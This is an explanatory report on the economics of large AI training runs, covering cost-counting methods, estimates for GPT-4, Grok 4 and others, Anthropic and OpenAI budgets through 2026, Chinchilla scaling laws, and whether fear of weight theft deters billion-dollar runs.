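# What limits spending on a single AI training run, and how much the risk of theft matters

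## The question and the terms it uses

A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained AI model into a working one. For the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer must pay for it before the model earns anything. How much a company will spend on a single run depends on the price of the chips, how much better a bigger run makes the model, what else the company could do with the same chips, and whether rivals can get hold of the result without paying for it.

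The worry about rivals came up in 2022, in the comments on a forum post by Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on the security team at the AI developer Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI. The post, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2022 and was also posted on LessWrong. Ladish and Heim argued that hackers working for states would target companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They thought AI projects were very hard to defend because there are so many ways in. The paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 31 authors, and every developer on such a project has a laptop and needs some access to the models. They worried that a stolen system could end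 up with somebody less careful than the people who built it, and that this could lead to catastrophe.

A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether companies are willing to spend less on a large model if thieves are likely to wipe out the competitive advantage it brings. The commenter suspected that this might be part of "why we don't get billion-dollar model runs", and thought engineering-heavy research was harder to steal because it is not kept in one place.

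The commenter claims that the risk of theft lowers spending on a single large model, and that engineering-heavy research is safer from thieves because no single file contains it. The first claim can explain why training runs in particular are missing only if the second is true. If research were as easy to steal as a model, fear of theft would reduce spending on both and give a company no reason to prefer one over the other. The harm the commenter had in mind also has to reach the developer through the market. An intelligence service that steals a model and uses it quietly takes no customers from the developer, however dangerous the theft may be for everyone else.

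The commenter's premise was true in 2022 but may no longer be. The largest known run as of that spring cost somewhere in the low tens of millions of dollars, far less than a billion. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, studied 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and found that costs grew by a factor of about three each year. The institute has since lowered that figure somewhat. In mid-2026, outside analysts still put the largest runs they could estimate in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but their estimates don't cover that year's best closed models, whose developers keep the details private. Those developers now have far larger budgets. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), in the Indian Express, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing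 and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026. A billion-dollar run would take up about a ninth of that, but the total covers serving customers as well as developing models, so it doesn't show whether such a run took place.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers are random at the start, so the first predictions are useless.

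The first and usually longest phase is pretraining. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with batch after batch of text. Engineers don't write in any facts or grammar, so everything the model can do at the end of pretraining comes from these adjustments.

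Liu, in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, describes a run of this kind with four numbers:

- *N*, the number of parameters
- *D*, the size of the training data, in tokens
- *C*, the compute, meaning the amount of calculation the run uses up
- *L*, the final loss, a measure of how badly the finished model still predicts the next token (lower is better)

The unit for *C* is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, or about six operations per parameter for each token. So a developer who doubles both the number of parameters and the number of tokens pays for four times the compute.

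Google's language model PaLM gives an idea of the scale of training runs at the time. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced it a month before the Ladish and Heim post. The model had 540 billion parameters and took roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Heim said it was, to his knowledge, the most compute-intensive model ever trained. Google ran 6,144 of its own chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 of them for another 336 hours, a total of about 8.4 million chip-hours over 64 days.

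A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant, so developers add a second phase, post-training. Part of it is more imitation, this time of well-written answers to requests. Another part, which has become important for recent models that reason at length, is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. A scoring program or another model marks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the compute in this phase goes into generating the attempts. Chips do less arithmetic per hour on that work than in pretraining, so a dollar of chip time buys fewer FLOP.

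At the end of the training run, the developer has a file containing the final weights. If each of PaLM's 540 billion parameters takes up two bytes, the file is about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### Final runs, experiments and inference

People who ask what it costs to train a model usually mean the final run, which is the training, from pretraining to post-training, that produces a model the developer releases or uses. Strictly, a training run is one continuous job, and a final run may consist of several in a row. Before the final run, developers have already used a lot of compute on trial runs at various sizes, on generating artificial training data, and on whole models they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). In this report, "research compute" means all of this compute, including final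 runs.

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is a separate expense that grows with the number of customers. The cost of a final run doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Company accounts separate the two only roughly. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that leaked financial documents show OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 and $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue", which probably includes much of the inference cost. The research and development figure covers the entire research effort, including expenses unrelated to chips, so it isn't the price of one model or even of several.

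So what would a billion-dollar run be, physically? Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that is easy to turn around:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that the job achieves, and the 3,600 converts hours to seconds. For the Nvidia H800, a chip that Chinese developers use, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the midpoints of both ranges, a billion dollars buys about 444 million chip-hours, or about 206,000 chips running continuously for 90 days. They would perform around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 160 times what PaLM took. At the ends of the ranges, the 4 × 10²⁶ becomes about 2 × 10²⁶ or 8 × 10²⁶, so "a billion-dollar run" only loosely describes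 an amount of computing.

People also often disagree on how to count the dollars. The formula above prices the run's chips at a rental rate. Many large developers own their chips or lease them for years, and for them Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* counts the amortised cost, which is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus the energy. A company can spend several billion dollars on a cluster, train a model on it for three months, and correctly put the amortised cost of the run at a few hundred million, because the chips go on to do other work. The commenter didn't specify a method. The choice made no difference in 2022, when the largest runs fell far short of a billion dollars by any method, but it might for 2026.

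### Why a company might hesitate

Two features of a final run make the commenter's suspicion reasonable. The first is that the cost is sunk. The developer has used the chip time before it can properly test the finished model or sell access to it, and can't get that time back if the model sells poorly. An oil company that drills a dry well is in the same position. The second is that someone can steal the finished model by copying it to a portable drive, whereas a productive well can't be carried away.

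A training run produces a file, and a copy of the file works as well as the original. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without the developer's involvement. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a security researcher, pointed out that the developer's monitoring then no longer applies. A thief who sold access to the model would have to pay for little besides inference, while the developer must also earn back the cost of the training run. If the two competed for the same customers, the thief could profitably charge a price too low for the developer ever to recover that cost. Economists use the term appropriability for the degree to which whoever pays for an innovation can keep the profit from it. When appropriability is low, companies have reason to invest less than the innovation is worth to society.

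Engineering-heavy research seems different because it produces know-how, such as which methods work, which data help, and which settings make a large run fail partway through. Some of this is in code and documents, and much of it is in the heads of people who have watched runs fail. Someone who steals the weights gets the current model but little of the know-how needed to build the next one. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a stolen file reveals the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) "but not much else".

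Know-how can still leak without a break-in, because researchers change employers, publish papers and talk to each other. Another reader in the Ladish and Heim thread doubted that much of the research that advances AI passes between groups through espionage. If so, spies may matter less than the commenter feared, though research may still leak in these other ways.

### The other candidates

The risk of theft is only one possible reason why no one had done a billion-dollar training run, and in 2022 there were more ordinary ones. A billion dollars was a lot of money for an industry with few paying customers, and a company that cannot see how a product will earn back its cost would be deterred even without a risk of theft. The returns to size may also have been too small. Larger runs produce better models, but ten times the compute does not make a model ten times as useful, and at some point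 the next improvement is worth less than it costs.

Even a company that has the money and expects larger training runs to produce better models may have better uses for its chips. It can use a large cluster for a month to do one final run or hundreds of experiments, and it may learn from the experiments how to get the same model for much less money.

Other limits have little to do with anyone's judgement about value. A run that goes on too long finishes with outdated methods and chips, behind a competitor who started later. The developer also needs enough chips, electricity to power them, and connections fast enough for them to work on a single job. Somebody has to finance all this well before the revenue arrives. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic must book much of its computing capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use.

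Copying, the last possible limit on spending, covers more than the "cybertheft" in the original comment. It includes weight theft, which means taking the model's file without permission, and leaks of know-how. It also includes distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers and so gains some of its abilities without access to the file. A developer needs quite different defences against each, and the damage to its sales might differ too. In the only direct reply to the comment, someone objected that film studios and software companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that anyone can copy, and that a developer could buy insurance.

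These explanations can all be partly true, so it is hard to say how much each contributed in 2022. The enormous growth in developers' spending on computing since then offers a little evidence, because a model is still a file that can be copied. If fear of copying limited training runs in 2022, either the risk has since fallen or the expected reward has grown so much that companies now accept the risk. Neither change is needed to explain the growth in spending if the main obstacles were money and chips.

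## What the largest training runs have cost

The largest training run with a public compute estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times as much as PaLM. It probably cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The range is wide partly because xAI discloses little about the run, and partly because the estimate depends on assumptions about prices and efficiency. People also use four different definitions of a training run's cost, and for the same run the highest figure can be twenty times the lowest.

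### Four ways of counting

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the chips, servers and network used to train it cost $800 million to buy. The paper puts the amortised cost of the run, including energy, at $40 million.

To work out how much of the purchase price a run uses up, Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year, because newer chips do more work for the money. As a formula:

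amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The value per chip includes the chip's share of the servers and the network. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the 28 per cent annual loss restated as a continuous rate. Energy is an additional cost.

For a three-month run on a new $800 million cluster, the formula gives a cost of about $64 million. If the cluster is two years old when the run starts, it is worth about $420 million, and the same run costs about $34 million. Using older chips can therefore nearly halve the cost of a run without changing the model. The estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra was $30 million, less than for GPT-4, even though Gemini Ultra took more compute. In the first version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues attributed this to Google making its own chips, which avoids a chipmaker's markup, and to those chips having lost more than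 half their value by the time of the run.

The rental price is simpler to calculate. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a cloud provider's hourly charge. For the models in the study, it was about twice the amortised cost on average. Cottier and colleagues think it overstates what most developers paid, since they either owned their chips or had private deals. That caution applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that matter most here, because they own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Their cost is the rent they have negotiated, and the chips' owners bear the amortised cost.

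The broadest measure is the total cost of developing a model, which also includes experiments, failed attempts, testing and research staff pay. Cottier and colleagues estimated this for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's imitation of GPT-3. They assumed that the total computing for a model was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, which puts GPT-4's computing cost at $48 million to $160 million, excluding salaries. To estimate salaries, they used the list of contributors to each model. For most of the models, they assumed that a typical contributor had spent about a fifth of their working time on it, at a full-time cost of around $330,000 a year.

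Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, hardware for 47 to 64 per cent, and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. Much of the staff share is company stock, and excluding it lowers that share to between 19 and 33 per cent. All these figures are rough, and the multiple for experiments in particular looks low compared with later evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute in 2024 as on its final training runs, although that figure covers all the company's research, not only the work on one model.

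The relevant cost for theft is the amortised cost or rent of the chip time used to train the model, not the purchase price of the cluster. A thief who copies the weights devalues that chip time, but the developer still has the cluster and can keep using it or rent it out. Some of the wider development cost is at risk too, but part of it bought know-how that the developer keeps and can use for the next model. A company could therefore put $800 million into a cluster in 2022 and still be quite nervous about spending a fraction of that on any one model's weights.

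### The price of Grok 4

Denain and Wu's formula for converting FLOP into dollars gives an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for Grok 4's training run. xAI trained the model on Nvidia H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H800, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Dividing Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ training FLOP by that hourly figure gives about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $0.8 billion. At $2.50, it would cost $1.0 billion, which would make Grok 4 the billion-dollar run that the commenter had found missing three years before.

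Epoch AI's own estimate of Grok 4's cost is a good deal lower, at $490 million. The gap comes from the number of chip-hours, not the hourly price, which Epoch AI assumes is $1.90 to $2.20. Epoch AI counts 246 million chip-hours, roughly what 100,000 chips deliver in 102 days. It based that count on what was known about the resources behind Grok 3, the previous model, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled them up, rather than dividing FLOP by speed.

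The two Epoch AI figures sit uneasily together. To do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to reach about 57 per cent of their peak. That is far above the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, and they assume less still for reinforcement learning, which was a large part of Grok 4's training. There are a few ways out:

- The compute estimate may be too high. At 35 per cent utilisation, 246 million hours yield about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
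- The hours may be too low, in which case the cost is nearer the $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion of the calculation above.
- xAI may have done much of the arithmetic with shorter numbers (8 bits each instead of 16), which lets a chip do more operations per second. With the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800, the implied utilisation drops to a believable 37 per cent.

Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". The $490 million estimate therefore seems too uncertain to show that the billion-dollar figure is an exaggeration. But if 246 million hours is right, the run would have cost a billion dollars only at about $4 an hour, well above what Epoch AI thinks an H100 rented for.

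Epoch AI also estimated the run's cost by adding hardware depreciation to the cost of power, and again got $490 million. Cottier and colleagues found a factor of two between renting and owning for older models, but there was no such gap here because renting an H100, at around $2 an hour, cost about as much as owning one. The electricity, some 310 gigawatt-hours, would have cost between $25 million and $62 million at the tariffs Epoch AI assumes. Power is a small part of the cost even for a run of this size, although getting enough of it in one place is a separate problem.

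### The trend and the projection for 2027

When Cottier and colleagues published their study, GPT-4 was still the most expensive run they could estimate. They found that amortised cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling every nine months, across 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive when released. Costs based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year. Growth rose to about three times a year when they left out models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are harder to estimate because Google doesn't sell them.

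Compute has grown faster than cost. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The compute and cost estimates cover different periods and samples, but most of the gap must come from chips doing more arithmetic per dollar. A developer whose budget stayed flat would still have trained larger models each year.

The projection starts at $40 million in March 2023 and, with growth of 2.4 times a year, reaches about a billion dollars at the start of 2027. It assumes that growth continues at that rate and doesn't address whether such a run would be profitable. The trend is also more certain than the cost estimates for individual models. In the first version of the paper, Cottier and colleagues wrote that their estimate for a single model could be off by a factor of three or four, or five for a model trained on Google's chips.

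The projection has held up rather well so far, and may even have been too slow. The trend line reached about $310 million in July 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. That gap is within the error of any single estimate. If the Grok 4 estimate is right and growth continues at the same rate, the record will pass a billion dollars around May 2026. Growth rates at the ends of the confidence interval would put the date in March or July.

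No published estimate shows that this happened. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. But this record can only rise when a developer reveals enough for someone to estimate a run's cost, so a flat stretch in 2026 could mean either that costs stopped growing or that developers revealed too little to show the growth.

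### Record runs since GPT-4

The table gives the main steps that have some public basis. The figures in the last column don't all measure the same thing.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 1–4 × 10²⁵ | $40 million amortised (Cottier and colleagues) |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | more than GPT-4 | $30 million amortised (Cottier and colleagues) |
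| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | over 10²⁶ | $160 million or more, by the formula at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | perhaps similar to Grok 3 | some part of the $500 million that all OpenAI's final runs of 2024 cost (Denain and Wu) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million (Epoch AI), or $0.8–1.0 billion by the formula |

Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027, so training runs that cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars are becoming common.

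Estimates for Anthropic's models are weaker, and some are circular. The company indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a mid-sized model of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so calculating the cost from this range just reproduces the company's figure. For the larger Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI has only a guess of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels speculative. That much compute would cost about $240 million on the same assumptions as for Grok 3.

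These figures make it possible to check a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2024 he said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that same year, and that runs of up to ten billion dollars would follow within two more. Cottier and colleagues, who report the forecast, take him to mean amortised cost. (Their wording could also mean ten runs of a billion dollars each, which would be no easier to confirm.)

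On the public evidence, the 2024 part was wrong, or at least early. OpenAI's final runs for that year cost about half a billion dollars in total. Grok 4 came a year later, and it cost a billion only under the higher cost assumptions. Anthropic could hardly have done a billion-dollar run in 2024. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and that its spending has grown about fourfold a year. That suggests it spent less than $2 billion on computing in 2024, so a billion-dollar run would have taken more than half of the total.

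Amodei may have been counting costs differently. GPT-4 had already come close to $1 billion two years before he spoke, if measured by the purchase price of its hardware. A 2024 model may well have reached $1 billion if all development costs, including experiments, are counted. Executives seldom define the training costs they cite, so this ambiguity is common.

No known training run as of 2026 has cost close to ten billion dollars. A run that size would have cost more than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of that year.

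### Company budgets in 2026

For 2026, only company totals are public, not the costs of individual runs. Anthropic's totals are the best because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares. It spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and $9.86 billion in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of $18.8 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

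According to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing came under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Sacra's ratios of revenue to computing imply that Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, so spending rose by about $4.3 billion in the third, which is less than the total for short-term purchases. Multiplying third-quarter spending by four gives $40 billion a year, but some of that reflects a higher price for the same chips.

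Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't separate training from research, or either of them from the company's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated spending on model development by subtraction. Of the $8.95 billion total for the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and serving free users cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or two thirds, for training, research and internal use. Internal use complicates the estimate because employees who write code or draft documents with Claude are running inference, some of which is unrelated to building the next model.

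OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so its totals are less certain. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. OpenAI's leaked accounts for that year are roughly consistent with this figure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that close to half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. That is also about $17 billion, though some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for other things, and OpenAI also rents from other companies.

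Press reports have put OpenAI's training budget for 2026 at about $25 billion. OpenAI has published no account to check this against, but Epoch AI's figures lead to the same number. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference, and half of $50 billion is $25 billion. The reports may have reached the figure another way, but a sum that large makes sense only as research compute, not as the price of a training run.

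### What one run could have cost in 2026

Estimating the cost of a single run from these totals requires three assumptions. The first is the share of compute that goes to research, and two thirds at Anthropic and half at OpenAI seem reasonable. The second is the share of research compute that goes to final runs. Denain and Wu estimate this at between about 10 and 23 per cent for three companies, and their figure for OpenAI in 2024 is the lowest. The third is the share of spending on final runs that goes to the largest one. There is no data on this, so the table uses half.

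| Billions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, January–September 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | 7.3 | 18.8 | about 17 | about 50 |
| Research compute | 4.9 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 25 |
| All final runs | 0.5–1.1 | 1.3–2.9 | 0.9–2.0 | 2.5–5.8 |
| Largest single run | 0.2–0.6 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.0 | 1.3–2.9 |

On these assumptions, neither company probably made a billion-dollar run in 2025. Anthropic may or may not have made one in 2026, while OpenAI's largest run that year would have cost more than a billion dollars even at the low end, provided the company spent what it planned to. These estimates are the best reason to think that the commenter's premise no longer holds, but they are inferred from budgets because nobody outside the companies has seen what such a run cost.

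These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about the largest run. If OpenAI divided the money among several models and the largest got a quarter, the range for 2026 becomes $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion, so the run may have cost less than $1 billion. The research share could also be wrong. Anthropic buys short-term computing when customers want more than its existing capacity can provide, so perhaps all $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter was spent on serving them. In that case, research compute for the nine months was closer to $9.2 billion, and the largest run cost between $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion. The table probably slightly overstates Anthropic's figure for 2025, since Tom's Hardware's minimum for training, research and internal use in the first half of that year was only about half of the total.

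The share spent on final runs is also uncertain, because the data come from 2024 and 2025 and from only three companies, two of them far smaller than OpenAI. The share could have risen or fallen since. Longer reinforcement learning makes final runs more expensive, but a company with more chips can also try out more ideas.

Chip counts support the same conclusion as the budgets, and they don't depend on prices. The calculation for Grok 4 gave about 400 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A run of that size would have used all of them for more than five months. Two years later OpenAI had about 1.74 million, so it could have done the same run in about three months on a tenth of its chips, leaving the rest for customers and experiments. Anthropic, with around 1.19 million, would have needed about 14 per cent of its chips to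 do the run in the same time.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is harder to place, as it publishes no comparable split of its spending. Claims have circulated that it is training a model with 10 trillion parameters. These are unconfirmed, and the number of parameters would not settle the price even if it were right. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour on H100s, that is about $1.9 billion. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the rule. If this one used a tenth of them, the pretraining would cost less than $200 million, which is well below either estimate for Grok 4.

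## What a larger training run buys

A company that can afford a billion-dollar run still has to decide whether the model would be good enough to earn the money back. It can partly estimate this in advance, because a model's loss, or prediction error, falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute increases, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

### The formula and ten times the compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their final losses:

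L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

As before, *L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the data:

- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- *A* and *a* describe the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. *A* sets how large it is, and *a* sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
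- *B* and *b* do the same for the extra loss from limited training data.

A/N^a and B/D^b together are the reducible loss, which is the part a developer can pay to remove.

The constants in the original paper were wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again:

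L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Since compute is about 6*ND*, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Making the model 1 per cent larger lowers A/N^a by about *a* per cent, but it also means about 1 per cent less data, which raises B/D^b by about *b* per cent. The best split is the one where the gain and the loss cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

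Combining this with C = 6ND makes *N* grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and *D* as C^(a/(a+b)). Both parts of the reducible loss then shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b)) = C^(−0.178)

With ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.3 times as large and is trained on about 3.1 times as many tokens. The reducible loss falls to 66 per cent of its previous value (10^(−0.178)). Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

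The table applies the corrected formula to runs of different prices, using the earlier estimate that a billion dollars buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Cost of the run | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
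|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.111 | 1.929 | 14.5% |
| $100 million | 4 × 10²⁵ | 0.074 | 1.891 | 15.1% |
| $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.049 | 1.866 | 15.5% |
| $10 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ | 0.032 | 1.850 | 15.7% |

The training run in each row costs ten times as much as the one above it and yields about two thirds of the previous improvement, so a dollar buys roughly a fifteenth as much improvement.

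These figures are a long extrapolation from the formula. A billion-dollar run would use over 100,000 times the compute of the largest fixed-budget experiments that Hoffmann and colleagues ran. The standard error on *E* is 0.03, and the reducible loss left at a billion dollars is only 0.05, so the fit can't show how close such a run would come to the minimum loss. Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter could be optimal at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the best balance between parameters and data is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula and compares the two on several sets of runs. On one set, the older formula's errors were two to three times as large outside the fitted range as inside it.

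In the spring of 2022, the scaling law also gave companies a reason not to raise their training budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the largest models of the day had far too many parameters for the amount of data they were trained on. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with more than seven times as many parameters. Google's PaLM had the same imbalance, at about 1.4 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a balanced run could have reached PaLM's loss with a little under 60 per cent of the compute. A company could make this saving only once, but until it did, a much larger run was a poor way to get a better model.

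### What a fall in loss is worth

Even a rise from 15.1 to 15.5 per cent may be worth $900 million. The loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are either easy for any model or impossible for every model, so it may barely change even when the model gets much better at the few tokens that determine whether a proof or a program is correct. Small gains also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps in a row about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for a model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time.

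Some measurements suggest that larger runs help more on difficult text. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the losses of Magic's own models at roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The three tenfold steps cut the loss on reasoning about unseen mathematics problems by 13, 16 and 9 per cent. The formula gives cuts of 7, 5 and 4 per cent for general text over the same range. The comparison is only suggestive, because Magic is advertising its methods and its models differ from those of Hoffmann and colleagues in many other ways.

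Nobody has a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave losses for the company's models after pretraining. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so these numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Models below 0.8 became very strong at mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer planning a larger run can therefore predict its loss quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do.

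A more capable model doesn't reliably bring in more revenue either, because customers compare models with each other. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus ties usage and revenue to new releases and calls for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but growth had slowed to 45 per cent over three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. If he's right, a model can improve and still lose sales because a competitor's model improved more.

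### When to stop

A developer should enlarge the run until the last dollar earns no more there than it would in its best other use. In terms of the scaling law, it stops when

value of a unit fall in loss × fall in loss per extra dollar = return on a dollar elsewhere

Suppose a company's only alternative to spending money on a training run is to keep it. On a $100 million run, the last million dollars lowers the model's loss by about 0.00013. For that million to pay for itself, a 0.01 drop in loss must be worth about $76 million in profit. On a billion-dollar run, the same drop must be worth about $1.1 billion, which would have been very unlikely in 2022 but is at least possible for a company with Anthropic's revenue in 2026.

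The rule also links the best size for a run to the size of the market. If each reduction in loss becomes ten times as valuable and nothing else changes, the best run size grows about sevenfold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, which by this rule would justify a run about eight times as large. But other uses of the money also became more valuable, and OpenAI's decisions in 2025 show how much that matters.

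### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* checks whether the model improved as much as that increase should have made it improve. The article fits a line relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, all from 2024 and ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was on or above that line. This is decent evidence that pretraining hadn't stopped working, though it's an easy test to pass. The line accounts only for compute, and GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of better methods, so it ought to have beaten the line.

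GPT-4.5 still disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5 was also expensive. *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Prices include profit, so they don't reveal the cost of inference, but a price 10 to 15 times higher probably reflects a much larger model.

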